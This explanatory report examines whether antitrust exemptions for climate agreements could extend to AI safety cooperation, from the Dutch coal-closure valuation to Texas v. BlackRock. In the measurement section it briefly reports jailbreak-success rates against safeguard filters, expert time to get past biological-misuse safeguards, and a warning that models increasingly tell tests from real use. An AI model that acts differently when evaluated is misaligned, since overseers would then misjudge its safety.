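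The CMA's exception for climate agreements, as written, does not cover AI safety agreements. The CMA's reasons might still support a similar exception for AI, since some of the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, most of it would fall on people who are not customers, and a developer that slows down alone loses ground to competitors. However, AI safety lacks a binding commitment by governments.

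Even a commitment of that kind might not be enough, judging by the treatment of biodiversity. During the consultation, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb argued that the loss of species also poses a grave risk, worries the public and is the subject of international agreements. Holmes (2023), writing with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, called it an existential threat and asked the CMA at least to promise a review. Biodiversity also had a numerical target, because governments had agreed in December 2022 to protect 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. The CMA still limited the exception to climate change, though it said it would keep the question under review. If an agreement helps both the climate and wildlife, only its climate benefits get the generous treatment. AI safety has a weaker claim than biodiversity did, because it has no international target.

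### When a law makes an agreement unnecessary

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have a chapter on sustainability agreements, which is wider in scope than the British guidance. Colangelo (2024), in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, lists human rights, animal welfare and "resilient infrastructure and innovation" among the accepted aims, so an agreement between developers to protect power grids from AI-assisted attacks might fall within its scope. But the EU has no climate exception like Britain's and, according to Dolmans and colleagues, counts only the benefits to consumers of the affected products.

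In the EU, a public target can even count against an agreement. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement only if its restrictions on competition are indispensable. Under the guidelines, they generally aren't if EU or national law already requires companies to meet a concrete sustainability goal, because the legislature has decided that each company should comply by itself. For example, if the law required every carmaker to halve a pollutant by 2030, the carmakers couldn't justify a cartel as a way to comply.

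This rule has limits, and an agreement can still be indispensable in some circumstances:

- **Lower cost.** Companies may be able to show that they need to cooperate to reach the required goal more cheaply. The CMA's draft has a similar test and adds cases in which cooperation reaches the goal sooner.
- **Gaps in the law.** The guidelines recognise that agreements can deal with market failures that public policy has not fully solved. The CMA's draft asks the parties to explain where existing rules fall short and why they need each other to do better.
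- **Unenforced treaties.** Companies may agree to follow a binding treaty that a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced. If that is the agreement's only aim and the treaty's requirements are precise enough, it raises no competition concern in the first place, so the companies need no exemption.

The last of these would cover a treaty ban on child labour or on a named pollutant. It fits the Paris Agreement poorly, because the temperature goal is a collective aim for states and does not specify how much any company should emit. Companies that wanted to rely on a future treaty requiring humans to stay in control of AI would face the same vagueness.

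The EU's farming rules show another way to build an agreement on existing law. Farmers and food companies can get an antitrust exemption only if they aim at least slightly above the legal minimum, according to Mondaq's *New EU antitrust guidelines for food agri sustainability agreements*. That minimum is the baseline for judging what the agreement adds. The results must be measurable or, where measurement is not appropriate, at least observable and describable. No equivalent exemption exists for AI, but one would help developers, who can often describe a safety improvement but not put a number on it.

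A public target therefore supports an agreement between companies better when it binds the government rather than each company. Britain's net-zero law binds the government but doesn't require any supermarket to reach zero by a given date. It shows that the country has chosen the goal and leaves companies plenty to do. A law that requires each company to reach a fixed result shows the public goal just as well, but it leaves less for an agreement to achieve.

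Environmental aims have one more advantage in Europe. Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires all EU policies to take account of environmental protection. The treaty has similar but more general clauses on health and consumer protection, and nothing on AI safety. Galli and Santoni (2026) think that the treaties give sustainability a constitutional basis in competition law, but that the evidence required under Article 101(3) limits the practical value of that basis.

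### Little shelter in the United States

A government's endorsement of an agreement's aim would help little in an American court, where the engineers' public safety argument failed. Plaintiffs can even use public targets against companies, as in *Texas v. BlackRock*, where they cite net-zero pledges as evidence of a conspiracy.

The federal government has also abandoned the target. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered the country's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered a withdrawal from the United Nations climate convention, the treaty underlying the Paris Agreement. An American bank that defends itself by citing the Paris goals is now relying on a policy that its own government rejects.

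A public target might still help companies answer a charge of collusion. If twenty companies choose 2050 as their net-zero date, the obvious explanation is that scientists and governments named that year, so the shared date is weak evidence that the companies conspired. AI developers with similar safety policies could defend themselves the same way if a law required those policies. Promises to stop training in the same month would be much harder to explain this way, because no law or public target names that month.

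Governments that still support climate targets can also weaken them. Scottish law required a 75% cut in emissions by 2030, but the Scottish Parliament dropped the target in 2024 after the government admitted that the country would miss it. An agreement that relies on a public target needs a plan for when the target changes.

### What AI policy offers instead

The strongest binding rules are in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, it has imposed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those capable enough to do serious harm on a large scale). A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

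A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to define measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and to decide whether the risk is acceptable before they go ahead. They choose the tiers and how much risk is acceptable themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

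The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closest to a shared promise to stop. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Governments at the summit also planned to work on common thresholds, which might have become AI's version of the 1.5°C goal, but the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced none.

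California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't set an acceptable probability for such an incident, so a developer that tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance and another that tolerates one in a million could both comply.

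Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

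British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office described it as an agreement between nations that humans must always keep control of AI, with provisions for independent checks and for disclosing risks and incidents. Britain will pursue the compact while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

The table compares these candidates with Britain's net-zero law.

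| Public anchor | Binding? | Does it state a measurable level of risk? | Whom does it cover? | What is left for an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK net-zero law** (for comparison) | Yes, on the government | It sets a measurable result: net zero by 2050 | The state, not each company | Most of the work of reaching the goal |
| **EU AI Act** | Yes | No; the training figure decides who is covered, not how safe a model must be | Providers of models with systemic risk that are sold in the EU | Common tests, a common limit, anything above the legal duties |
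| **EU code of practice** | Only on those who sign | No common level; each signatory defines measurable tiers | Signatories | Matching the tiers across companies |
| **Seoul commitments** | No | No common level; each company sets its own thresholds | Sixteen original signatories in several regions | Common thresholds, checking, a joint response when a model crosses one |
| **California's SB 53** | Yes | Partly; it defines the harm but not an acceptable probability | Large frontier developers | An acceptable probability, common tests, coordinated action |
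| **US bills of late 2026** | No; none is law | None reported; the government would judge which models to block | Frontier developers | Safety standards under the FRONTIER Act; much less under the other two |
| **Manchester Compact** | No; only a proposal | No; it rests on a principle of human control | Governments that join | Nearly everything, including a definition of losing control |

All of these would help developers show that severe AI risk is a public concern and not something they invented to justify a cartel. They are much less useful for showing that a particular agreement requires the right amount of restraint. A climate alliance can compare its plan with a path to net zero, but developers who agree to stop at a certain capability have no public document that sets that limit.

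The lack of a required level of risk reduction does have one advantage in the EU. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk without fixing how far, so they can argue that a common threshold would fill a gap in the law. If the Act set a precise limit, the Commission could object to a joint threshold on the grounds that each developer must meet the limit on its own. The argument for joint testing is even better, since testing a model once to a shared standard may cost less than having every company and customer repeat the test. A pause would need much stronger evidence, because its members would have to show why separate compliance with the Act would leave a serious danger that only a joint halt could remove.

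No existing rule obliges developers to act together. This matters in Britain because, according to the CMA's draft, the ban on anticompetitive agreements exempts cooperation that a legal requirement makes necessary but not cooperation that the law merely encourages. The Seoul commitments are encouragement at most. If a statute ordered developers to pause, the ban would not apply to any cooperation they needed to comply.

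### Can a developer's own thresholds take the place of a public target?

Without a public target for risk, developers might point to the limits they have already set themselves. The leading developers publish policies listing dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has a threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies have covered similar dangers.

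These thresholds have some of the qualities of a public target. Developers published them before any dispute arose, so a court could see that nobody made them up to excuse a particular pause. They are specific enough to test, even if the tests are imperfect. They also have some official backing, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and the EU's code calls for measurable tiers. Like these thresholds, a supplier's science-based climate target is one the company sets for itself.

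Suppliers base their climate targets on the same temperature goal and use the same published rules, so an outsider can check whether a target is too weak. AI developers lack a shared method, so two of them can start from different ideas of acceptable danger and both call the result a threshold. Their published thresholds also tend to describe a capability, such as helping a novice, without stating how likely or how large the resulting harm may be.

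A developer can also change its own threshold. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be sensible for a company that does not want to fall behind a careless competitor, but it makes the threshold depend partly on what rivals do, whereas the Paris goal stays at 1.5°C even if a coal company cheats.

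The legal risk grows once developers meet to agree on a single threshold, because they are then jointly deciding when products may reach the market, and nobody outside the industry has approved their decision. The CMA's exception requires a basis in legal requirements or well-established national or international targets, and a company's own policy is neither. For commercial reasons, developers with weak safeguards would want a threshold high enough not to affect them, while a leader with excellent safeguards might prefer one low enough to delay its competitors.

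A developer's thresholds can therefore define what an agreement measures, but they aren't evidence that the public chose the level. Outside approval would partly make up for this. Signatories of the EU's code already have to give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The office could compare the frameworks and publish a minimum it considers adequate. Developers who adopted that minimum, and stayed free to exceed it, would be much closer to the supermarkets' position than if they had negotiated the minimum themselves. But the AI Office's approval would not count as clearance under Article 101.

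## Can the benefits of AI safety cooperation be measured as climate benefits are?

The benefits of AI safety cooperation can so far be measured only partly. Regulators can value a climate agreement because they can estimate how much pollution it avoids and look up a price for each tonne. AI developers can measure whether a safeguard blocks an attack, but nobody can reliably measure how much an agreement changes the chance of a catastrophe. A lower chance of catastrophe is the main benefit a coordinated pause would have to show. Climate valuations are also less reliable than they look. In one Dutch case, the estimated annual benefit of the same cut in pollution rose from €30 million to about €400 million in under five years.

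### How a regulator valued the closure of five coal plants

The basic formula is short:

benefit = pollution avoided × value per unit

The regulator compares the result with what buyers lose, mostly through higher prices.

In September 2013 Dutch employers, trade unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed a national energy agreement. Under it, electricity producers planned to close five coal plants from the 1980s, three in January 2016 and two in July 2017. Their trade association asked the Dutch competition regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), whether the plan complied with competition law. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (2013) is an informal opinion, but it sets out the whole calculation.

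The plants made up about 10% of the country's generating capacity. Without them, the Netherlands would have to turn sooner to plants that cost more to run. ECN, an energy research institute, forecast that wholesale electricity prices would be 0.9% higher on average from 2016 to 2021. ACM calculated that electricity users would pay about €75 million more a year. It then valued the cleaner air:

| Pollutant | Avoided per year | Value per kilogram | Value per year |
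|---|---|---|---|
| **Nitrogen oxides** | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| **Sulphur dioxide** | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| **Fine particles** | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| **Carbon dioxide** | 4,700 million kg | Not counted | €0 |

The total is just over €29 million, which ACM rounded to €30 million. Buyers would have a net loss of about €45 million a year, so ACM saw too little basis for an exemption under Article 101(3).

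The values per kilogram came from two methods. The Netherlands would have had to meet its national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide anyway, so ACM used the cost of the other measures that the country could now skip. Fine particles had no ceiling, so ACM used an estimate of the damage they do, chiefly to health and life expectancy.

Some of ACM's other choices would cause trouble for AI developers. ACM counted no benefits after 2021, because it expected all five plants to have closed by then for commercial reasons. Developers who wanted to defend a pause would have to show what they would have built without it, and when. The electricity producers also said they would commit to offshore wind farms only if the closures went ahead. ACM refused to count the wind farms because they did not follow directly from the closures. When the industry disputed its assumptions, ACM replied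 that errors could go either way and that companies seeking an exemption have to prove their case. Developers would struggle to do that if their estimates ranged from almost no benefit to an enormous one.

### Why the carbon savings counted for nothing

Power plants in the EU need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the total number of allowances. When a coal plant closes, another company can buy the allowances it no longer needs and emit the same amount. In its press release *ACM: deal over closing down coal power plants harms consumers*, the regulator wrote that emissions "are merely transferred elsewhere". Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise.

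The waterbed effect is an extreme case of leakage, the part of a benefit that disappears because firms outside an agreement do what its members stopped doing. ACM found a small gain, since cheaper allowances would save other companies money. But those companies were spread across the European market, so very little of the gain would reach Dutch electricity users.

The Dutch government had the plants closed despite ACM's opinion, so the forecast could later be checked. Two master's students in Barcelona, Noviello and Tey (2021), did this in *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market*. After allowing for fuel prices, weather and other influences, they found that wholesale electricity prices were slightly lower following the closures. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell what prices would have been if the plants had stayed open.

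Their second finding is more useful. When they valued ACM's forecast of the pollution avoided with the methods the Dutch government was using by mid-2018, the closures were worth about €400 million a year, of which €270 million came from carbon dioxide. The official value of a kilogram of nitrogen oxides had risen from €9.40 to €34.70. The government had stopped assuming a waterbed effect, and the EU had reformed its market so that it could cancel surplus allowances.

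The carbon figure would still be hard to use in a competition case, because most of the people who benefit from slower warming do not buy Dutch electricity. But at the newer values, the reductions in other pollutants alone were worth about €135 million, well above the €75 million cost. A regulator using those values would probably have reached the opposite conclusion about the five plants.

### Leakage from an AI pause

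AI has no equivalent of the emissions cap, so if a member of a pause doesn't train a model, an outsider won't necessarily train it instead. Leakage would depend on how close the outsiders are to the frontier, and on whether customers, researchers and computing power move to them. It could exceed 100% if a careless developer took the lead while careful ones waited, because the pause would then make a catastrophe more likely.

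The European Commission's 2023 guidelines address leakage. If only two out of ten manufacturers stop selling wasteful washing machines, customers can buy them from the other eight, so an agreement will often need to cover much of the market. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22 for AI, because wider membership makes a slowdown more effective but leaves less of the competition that Article 101(3) requires.

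### Whose benefits count?

Critics of the coal opinion complained that ACM had ignored most of the closures' benefits. Henk Don, a member of ACM's board, replied in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that ACM had judged only whether the people who would pay for the closures got enough in return, not whether the closures were good for society. He argued that a broader test would let producers choose a public interest themselves and harm their buyers in its name. He thought politicians should weigh buyers' losses against other people's gains.

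The European Commission has kept this principle but applies it more generously. Companies can now rely on "collective benefits", which go to a wider part of society than the buyers. They must define the group that benefits and show that the buyers belong to it or substantially overlap with it. The buyers' own share of the benefit must outweigh what they lose. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. But people in Europe who buy sustainably grown cotton get almost nothing from cleaner water where the cotton grows, so that benefit counts only to the extent that they would pay extra for it.

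ACM's earlier *Draft guidelines 'Sustainability Agreements'* went further and would have allowed benefits to the whole of society to count if an agreement contributed to the government's objectives. Companies would not always have needed a numerical analysis, for instance if their combined market share was below 30%. ACM has since replaced the draft and moved closer to the Commission's position. Britain makes this kind of exception only for climate change.

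The result of applying the Commission's test to AI depends on the danger. An engineered pandemic would threaten AI users along with everyone else, so they clearly belong to the group that an agreement would protect. An attack on one country's hospitals is more like the cotton example, because most of the model's users live elsewhere. A safeguard that stops criminals from stealing customers' data is the easiest case, because those customers benefit directly.

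Even if a pause prevented a pandemic, only the users' share of the benefit would count, although they would bear all the losses from the pause. In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's population. If everyone faced the same danger, ChatGPT's users would suffer about a tenth of the harm. The share that counts could be larger, because the Commission also includes indirect customers, such as people who buy from a company that uses AI.

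Developers could try to add what their customers would pay to protect other people, which the Commission also allows. The Dutch case suggests this would not help much. In a 2013 survey, about a quarter of Dutch consumers said they would pay extra for green electricity, on average around €12 a month. From those answers, Noviello and Tey valued the coal closures at less than €25 million a year, the lowest of all their estimates. They explain that people are reluctant to pay for cleaner air when they can enjoy it at someone else's expense. People have the same reason to avoid paying for protection from an AI catastrophe.

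### What developers can already measure

Tests of safeguards produce the clearest numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, describes filters that screen what users ask a model and what it answers. In a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%. Like the coal calculation, these results give both a benefit and a cost to customers, but the benefit is measured in blocked attempts, and nobody has put a monetary value on those.

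The benefits could also be measured by the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's. That is real progress, although a determined attacker could still spend that long.

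Researchers can also measure what a model can do. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, scored 43.8% in April 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. The score shows that a model could give expert help, but not how many people would misuse that help or whether they could do the laboratory work.

Incident counts are weaker evidence. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. But people also used AI much more, and the count depends on what people notice and report. An agreement to share incidents would probably raise the count at first, even if it made AI safer. A count of small failures is also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

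All these measurements have a weakness that emissions data lack, because some AI models behave differently when watched and power plants do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Good test results may therefore overstate how safe a model will be after release.

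### From test results to the chance of a catastrophe

To value a pause as ACM valued the coal closures, developers would need to turn test results into probabilities. Researchers have started to do this for particular dangers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks. For each, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage done. Experts linked these quantities to AI models' scores on hacking tests, and a computer simulation combined the estimates. The method makes every assumption visible, so a regulator could challenge each one. But the link between a test score and a real attack still rests on expert judgment.

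*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer to the figure a regulator would want. It surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if AI models also had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

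These answers allow a rough calculation like the one in the coal case. US regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1.3 trillion. A cut of 1.1 percentage points would then be worth about $14 billion a year. AI developers could claim only part of this, however, because they do not control the screening of DNA orders. The larger problem is that the 1.1 points are the difference between two opinions, whereas ACM could start from the known emissions of real power plants. The experts can also be wrong. Most of them expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests showed that a model already had.

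For broader catastrophes, experts don't agree even roughly. In a forecasting tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In 2025 the institute checked the short-term predictions that had come due and found no clear relation between people's accuracy on them and their views on extinction, so the record so far doesn't show which group to trust. Both groups had underestimated AI. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that this would happen by then.

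Part of the disagreement is about what AI is. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that may escape control. More test results will not easily reconcile them, because one camp can take a high score as evidence of a better tool while the other takes it as evidence of a more dangerous agent.

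Climate regulators also have better methods to draw on. According to the Hellenic Competition Commission's *Technical report on sustainability and competition*, the Dutch and Greek authorities asked three economists how to quantify an agreement's wider social benefits. The economists could use decades of work in environmental economics, whereas AI developers have no official handbook for valuing a safer model.

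Hua and Belfield point out that developers who agree to slow a race between them would also have to prove that racing makes AI less safe. This would be difficult because competition authorities normally assume that rivalry improves products, including their safety. Savings from sharing research costs are much easier to prove.

### A hypothetical break-even calculation

Developers who can't estimate a pause's benefit can still work out how large it would have to be. Suppose that a pause costs AI buyers $20 billion, and that it might prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The pause breaks even when:

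cut in probability = cost to buyers ÷ (harm × share of harm that counts × share of benefit left after leakage)

| Hypothetical case | Calculation | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| **All harm counts, no leakage** | $20 billion ÷ $10 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |
| **Half the benefit leaks away** | $20 billion ÷ $5 trillion | 0.4 percentage points |
| **Only a tenth of the harm counts** | $20 billion ÷ $1 trillion | 2 percentage points |
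| **Both** | $20 billion ÷ $500 billion | 4 percentage points |

In this example, the legal question of whose harm counts makes five times as much difference as the practical question of leakage. It can also decide the case before anyone examines how well the pause would work, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the chance of the catastrophe at 1% might accept the pause in the first two cases, but would have to reject it in the other two even if it removed the danger completely. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could accept it in all four.

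By the same arithmetic, milder agreements need much less proof. If a scheme for sharing information about attacks cost buyers $10 million, it would break even with a cut of 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000, under the harshest assumptions in the table. Nobody could measure a change that small, but the European Commission accepts that a detailed assessment is unnecessary when the harm to competition is clearly insignificant beside the benefits to buyers. Where there are no data for a calculation, it will consider other evidence of a clear and more than marginal benefit, and it particularly values reports by public authorities. Findings by a body such as the AI Security Institute would therefore carry more weight than the developers' own.

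For a pause, the calculation leaves out a good deal:

- **Leakage lowers the cost too.** If buyers can get a newer model from an outsider, they lose less from the pause. The Commission makes this point about the washing machines, but the table keeps the cost at $20 billion throughout.
- **A pause may only postpone the danger.** It reduces the risk for good only if people use the time well, for example to develop better safeguards.
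- **Timing matters.** Buyers pay at once, while the benefit may come years later. The Commission requires companies to discount future benefits, and it expects larger benefits the longer buyers have to wait.
- **Outsiders can lose as well as gain.** A pause might delay a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. Anyone who counts the strangers it protects should also count the patients who wait longer.
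- **The harm is a guess.** If it were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, every figure in the last column would be ten times smaller.

Because so many inputs are uncertain, developers could choose assumptions that justify almost any pause, and their opponents could use different ones to argue against every pause. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption people disagree about than for proving that a pause's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

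### Does any of this matter in an American court?

The benefits of AI safety cooperation perhaps cannot be counted directly, because the engineers' case leaves little room for a public safety defence, however well developers measure the benefit. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 also feared that if safety could outweigh harm to competition, companies would soon ask for "myriad other such factors" to count as well. American officials have had little reason to develop methods for weighing such benefits. In 2023, *Antitrust and Sustainability*, by Hearn, Hanawalt and Sachs, described US agencies as largely silent on sustainability, while European authorities were arguing over how to quantify its benefits, for whom and over what period.

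Measurement still matters for developers that sell in Europe, because they need evidence to meet the conditions of Article 101(3). In the United States, a measured fall in successful attacks can support the argument that joint safety work gives customers a better product.

These estimates are most useful to legislators, because they can count everyone who gains or loses. The Dutch government went ahead with the coal closures despite the regulator's opinion, and a legislature could likewise impose a pause that failed the competition test. But it would have to choose between expert estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of eight.

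## How did US officials act against climate alliances, and what did members do?

US officials used document demands, a congressional investigation and a major lawsuit against climate alliances, and most of the largest American members left. No court has ruled that any of the alliances broke antitrust law. Some firms cited legal risk when they left. Others gave different reasons, and Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024 probably influenced many of them.

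### The carmakers' deal with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by about 3.7% a year. The Trump administration was planning to freeze the federal standards, so the deal undercut its policy. Trump attacked the carmakers on Twitter on 21 August. A week later the Justice Department told the companies it was investigating whether they had illegally agreed with one another.

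The Justice Department dropped its investigation in February 2020 without bringing a case. That June John Elias, a career lawyer in its antitrust division, told Congress that political appointees had ordered the investigation the day after Trump's tweets. Makan Delrahim, who ran the division, had denied that politics played any part.

The four carmakers signed binding agreements with California in August 2020, and Volvo joined them. They had good commercial reasons to resist pressure from US officials, since the deal gave them several years of predictable rules in the country's largest car market. Banks and investors later had much less to gain from their alliances.

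### Letters, subpoenas and a "climate cartel"

The campaign against financial firms began with state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, who can demand a company's documents before filing a lawsuit. In October 2022 nineteen Republican attorneys general sent such demands to the six largest US banks, all members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The next month five Republican senators wrote to 51 law firms, telling them to warn clients about the antitrust risk of climate initiatives and to preserve relevant documents. Attorneys general wrote to more than 50 asset managers in March 2023 and to members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in May, giving the insurers a month to hand over their records.

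The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee focused on Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses the world's largest emitters to cut their emissions. The committee subpoenaed BlackRock and State Street in late 2023 and collected more than 2.5 million pages from its various targets. In June 2024 its Republican staff published a report accusing a "climate cartel" of activists and financial firms of colluding to force companies to decarbonise. The committee's Democrats replied that the investigation had found no evidence of an antitrust violation. In July the committee wrote to more than 130 other investors about their membership of Climate Action 100+.

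A second staff report, in December 2024, covered a 2021 campaign in which a small hedge fund won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of large investors. In October 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued a report on the same campaign and warned investors that joining forces to influence a company could bring additional scrutiny, according to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*.

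### Who left, and why

The insurers' alliance collapsed first. It had about 30 members at the start of 2023 and lost more than half of them by that summer. AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re left in the weeks after the attorneys general's letter. The alliance stopped requiring members to set emissions targets, but still closed in April 2024.

Climate Action 100+ had about 700 members when J.P. Morgan's asset management arm and State Street left in February 2024. BlackRock moved its membership to its international business at the same time. Together these moves removed nearly $14 trillion of managed assets from the group. Most of the other members stayed, many of them European.

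The six big American banks left the banking alliance between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025. Canadian and then British banks followed. The remaining members voted to shut the alliance down in October 2025, six months after they loosened its temperature goal. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, which had more than 325 members, suspended its work in January 2025, days after BlackRock left. It later announced a relaunch without the requirement to aim for net zero by 2050.

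The firms' explanations varied a good deal:

| Exit | Reason the firm gave | Other plausible causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Vanguard** from the asset managers' initiative, December 2022 | Membership confused investors about its independence | Attorneys general had just asked the federal energy regulator to limit its stakes in utilities |
| **Munich Re** from the insurers' alliance, March 2023 | Antitrust risk | None obvious |
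| **Zurich** from the insurers' alliance, April 2023 | It wanted to concentrate on helping customers cut emissions | Munich Re had left days earlier |
| **J.P. Morgan Asset Management** from Climate Action 100+, February 2024 | It had built its own team to deal with companies | The group was about to ask more of members; Congress was investigating |
| **State Street** from Climate Action 100+, February 2024 | The new requirements conflicted with its independent voting | The House subpoena |
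| **BlackRock** from the asset managers' initiative, January 2025 | Confusion about its practices, and legal inquiries by officials | The Texas lawsuit, lost state business, Trump's return |
| **Six largest US banks** from the banking alliance, December 2024 to January 2025 | Mostly that they would follow their own climate plans | Trump's election, state investigations, profitable lending to oil and gas |
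| **HSBC** from the banking alliance, July 2025 | The alliance had already helped banks set their first targets | American rivals had left; HSBC was reviewing its own targets |

Munich Re's exit is the clearest case of antitrust fear. The company said insurers could do very little together without serious antitrust risk, and that it would pursue its climate goals alone. BlackRock also cited legal concerns, but it objected to Climate Action 100+'s new requirements mainly because of its duty to put clients' financial interests first, which is not an antitrust question. The banks' exits are the hardest to interpret. All six stayed through two years of document demands from attorneys general, then left within nine weeks of the election. A firm that left because of antitrust risk might also avoid saying so, because a plaintiff could quote the statement.

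### What the states claim in *Texas v. BlackRock*

Eleven states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard on 27 November 2024, and Louisiana and Oklahoma joined in January 2025. Ken Paxton, the Texas Attorney General, said the three companies had "formed a cartel to rig the coal market".

All three mainly run index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the 500 largest American firms, so they own stakes in competing companies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the lawsuit concerns nine coal producers. The three managers together held between 25% and 34% of each of seven producers and smaller stakes in the other two.

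The states rely on two federal laws. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, they have to prove an agreement. They allege that the managers agreed to press the coal companies to produce less and to make them reveal their production plans. The second allegation depends on a climate disclosure that reports how much carbon is released when customers burn a company's coal. Anyone who knows that figure for future years, and how much carbon a tonne of coal releases, can work out how much coal the company expects to sell. The states say that competing producers could use the disclosures to keep output low.

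Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from acquiring or using shares if doing so may substantially reduce competition, even without an agreement. Investors are exempt if they bought the shares solely as an investment and don't use them to lessen competition. The states say the managers lost this exemption by voting against coal company directors over climate disclosures, or by pressing management directly.

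On 22 May 2025, the Justice Department and the FTC supported the states by filing their first formal statement in a federal court on the antitrust effects of owning shares in competing companies. They accepted that the law protects most index investing and ordinary advocacy about how companies are run, but argued that it does not protect investors who use shares in rival companies to reduce an entire market's output. The Justice Department's press release linked the filing to two of Trump's executive orders, one declaring an energy emergency and one calling for more coal production.

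### A "close call"

On 1 August 2025 Judge Kernodle dismissed three counts under state consumer protection or trade practice laws and let the other 18 proceed. Even taking the states' allegations as true, he found the existence of a conspiracy "a close call".

The states had no direct evidence of an agreement among the three managers. The judge reasoned that a firm signing a climate pledge makes a commitment to the public, but not necessarily to the other signatories. He relied instead on circumstantial evidence that BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the asset managers' initiative on the same day, State Street had followed a few weeks later, and all three had then pressured coal companies. They also had a financial motive, because their coal shares could gain from higher coal prices.

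The economic evidence depends heavily on the starting year. The states say that between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, the kind power stations burn, rose by 25.5% while the listed companies' output fell by 19.2%. The managers prefer to measure from 2020, which shows output rising. The states answer that the pandemic made 2020 abnormal. The judge provisionally accepted 2019 and left the dispute for later.

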